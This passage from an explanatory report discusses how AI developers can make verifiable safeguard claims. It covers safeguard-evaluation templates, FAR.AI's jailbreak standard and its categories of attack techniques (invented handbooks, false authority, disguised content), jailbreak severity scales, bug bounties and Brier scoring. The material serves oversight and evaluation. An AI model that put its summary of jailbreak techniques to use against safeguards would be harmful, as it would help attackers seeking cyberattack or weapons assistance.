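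Its probability words are harder to assess. Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment of this hidden kind is "very unlikely", based on four arguments. Anthropic says two of them make this "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely". Four fairly weak arguments can together support a stronger conclusion if they are independent, but not if they share a flaw. Readers can check the step to "very unlikely" only if Anthropic gives the probabilities these words stand for and explains how much the arguments overlap.

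### Standards, severity scales and bounties

To fill in the fields, developers can start from a template of questions that the UK's AI Security Institute has published with its principles for evaluating safeguards. The institute suggests that a developer begin by turning a rule for users into a requirement for safeguards. For example, "Users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". The developer then adds which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them, and lists the safeguards it plans to use.

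Next, the developer gathers evidence, for instance by having people attack the whole system or single layers of it. Outsiders should collect or assess this evidence. The developer also plans regular reassessments, then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes down why. The institute sees value in letting outsiders criticise this justification and in publishing it, redacted if necessary. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case for such safeguards.

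These steps cover most of the nine fields, but they don't include a withdrawal condition. The sample requirement is also absolute if taken literally, since a single successful user would violate it. A developer should add how much skill, time or money an attack should require, which also clarifies what result would show that the safeguards fall short.

#### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, provides a ready-made test. To meet the standard, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of certain jailbreaks reliably gets help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues build these jailbreaks from 67 techniques. Of these, 23 frame the harmful request, for example as a gap to fill in an invented technical handbook. Another 21 strengthen the attack, for example by claiming authority,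 17 disguise the content, and six follow up on the model's first answer. FAR.AI ran 1,500 of the more than 100 million valid combinations of these techniques.

Every defence needed to meet the standard is already public and in use by several leading developers. A model that fails could therefore be made more secure with ordinary engineering. A pass is much less informative, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls FAR.AI's ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

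A pass is also weaker evidence in some areas than in others. FAR.AI's grading program missed 33 percent of real jailbreaks in biology but 11 percent in cybersecurity. Reviewers of the test questions disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where a technical request can have a legitimate use. Developers who cite the standard should therefore report results by area. They should also name the version, because FAR.AI plans to make the standard stricter over time.

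#### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A count of jailbreaks gives equal weight to a trick that reveals one harmless fact and a method that helps experts attack a power grid. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a scale that separates such cases. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades jailbreaks on how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the method works and how easy it is to deploy. It resembles CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws.

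These criteria closely match three of the four in a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that Anthropic published with its list of prohibited uses. The fourth is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method. Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they didn't already have gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if nobody can fix the problem soon.

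With a scale like this, a developer can replace "robust" with "no known jailbreak at level 3 or above". But a jailbreak's level can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before the flaw was public, but would score 0 now because every scanner detects the flaw. A claim should therefore give the date of the rating.

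Secrecy also lowers the score, since a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets no points for being easy to find. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is a problem for a public claim, because a developer could keep "no critical jailbreak" true by persuading the finder to stay silent. Publishing the four scores separately would help. It would also avoid some of the false precision in the total, since an easily found method that helps attackers a little can have the same total as a secret one that helps them a lot.

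Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A shared scale would make claims easier to compare, but these companies sell the models they would be rating. An outside laboratory should at least review the ratings behind any public claim.

#### Paid invitations to refute

A bounty pays people who break a safeguard, so it openly invites them to try to meet the claim's withdrawal condition. Anthropic runs a bounty programme on HackerOne for potential cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that all leading AI companies must give outside researchers effective ways to report what they find.

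A bounty with no successful reports proves little unless the developer publishes how many people tried and for how long. The reward also has to be worth the work. If each searcher spends 300 hours, one in ten finds a jailbreak, and the reward is $15,000, the average pay is $5 an hour. Few experts would try, and the developer could mistake their absence for evidence of a strong safeguard.

Anthropic reviews the reports it receives, which is sensible for fixing flaws quickly. But a developer has an interest in rejecting a report that would refute its public claim, so an outside laboratory should decide whether the report meets the published withdrawal condition.

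### Scoring a developer's record

Once claims have expiry dates and withdrawal conditions, outsiders can count how many held. If the developer also stated a probability that each claim would hold, outsiders can calculate a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim held and 0 if it failed. The score ranges from 0 for a developer that was certain and right every time to 1 for one that was certain and wrong every time.

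Suppose a developer makes 20 claims, each with 90 percent confidence, and 12 hold. Each claim that held adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each that failed adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The score is

(12 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.33.

The same 20 outcomes would have given other forecasters these scores:

| Confidence stated every time | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100 percent ("unbreakable") | 0.40 |
| 90 percent | 0.33 |
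| 60 percent | 0.24 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 |

The developer would have done better by tossing a coin for every claim and reporting 50 percent. To see why 60 percent does best, let *f* be the stated probability and *h* the share of claims that held. The score is then

(*f* − *h*)² + *h*(1 − *h*).

The first part measures miscalibration and is zero when *f* equals *h*. For the developer it is 0.3² = 0.09, the difference between 0.33 and 0.24. Overstating and understating confidence both raise the score, so a developer gains nothing by hedging more than the evidence requires.

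If the claims were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of holding, bad luck would leave 12 or fewer holding only about once in 2,400 such sets. But claims about safeguards often fail together. One new jailbreak method could break eight of them in a week, and those eight failures would amount to one surprise. Scorers should therefore group the claims that the same attack broke.

Developers could also improve their scores by making easy claims. If a company gives 95 percent confidence to 20 claims about outdated attacks, and 19 hold, it scores 0.0475. That is far better than 0.24, though the company may know less about its safeguards than a competitor that made harder claims. Only scores on the same claims are comparable, so an outsider should choose the questions and put them to several developers, and perhaps to independent forecasters. A developer could also update its filters every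 fortnight so that its claims lapse before anyone breaks them. Publishing the number of claims that lapsed early would expose this.

A harder problem is that the worst disasters happen too rarely to test predictions about them. Suppose a company puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 and a critic puts it at one in 100. The company would give a 98 percent chance of 20 years without a catastrophe, and the critic would give 82 percent. Twenty years without one would therefore do little to show who was right.

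Outsiders can still test parts of the argument behind the company's estimate. If the argument depends on testers finding no serious jailbreak before March, or on monitors catching 95 percent of planted attacks within a day, outsiders can score those predictions within months. If the company proves badly overconfident about them, its estimate for the catastrophe deserves little trust. Good scores are weaker evidence in the estimate's favor, because someone who predicts ordinary jailbreaks well may be no better than others at predicting an event that has never happened.
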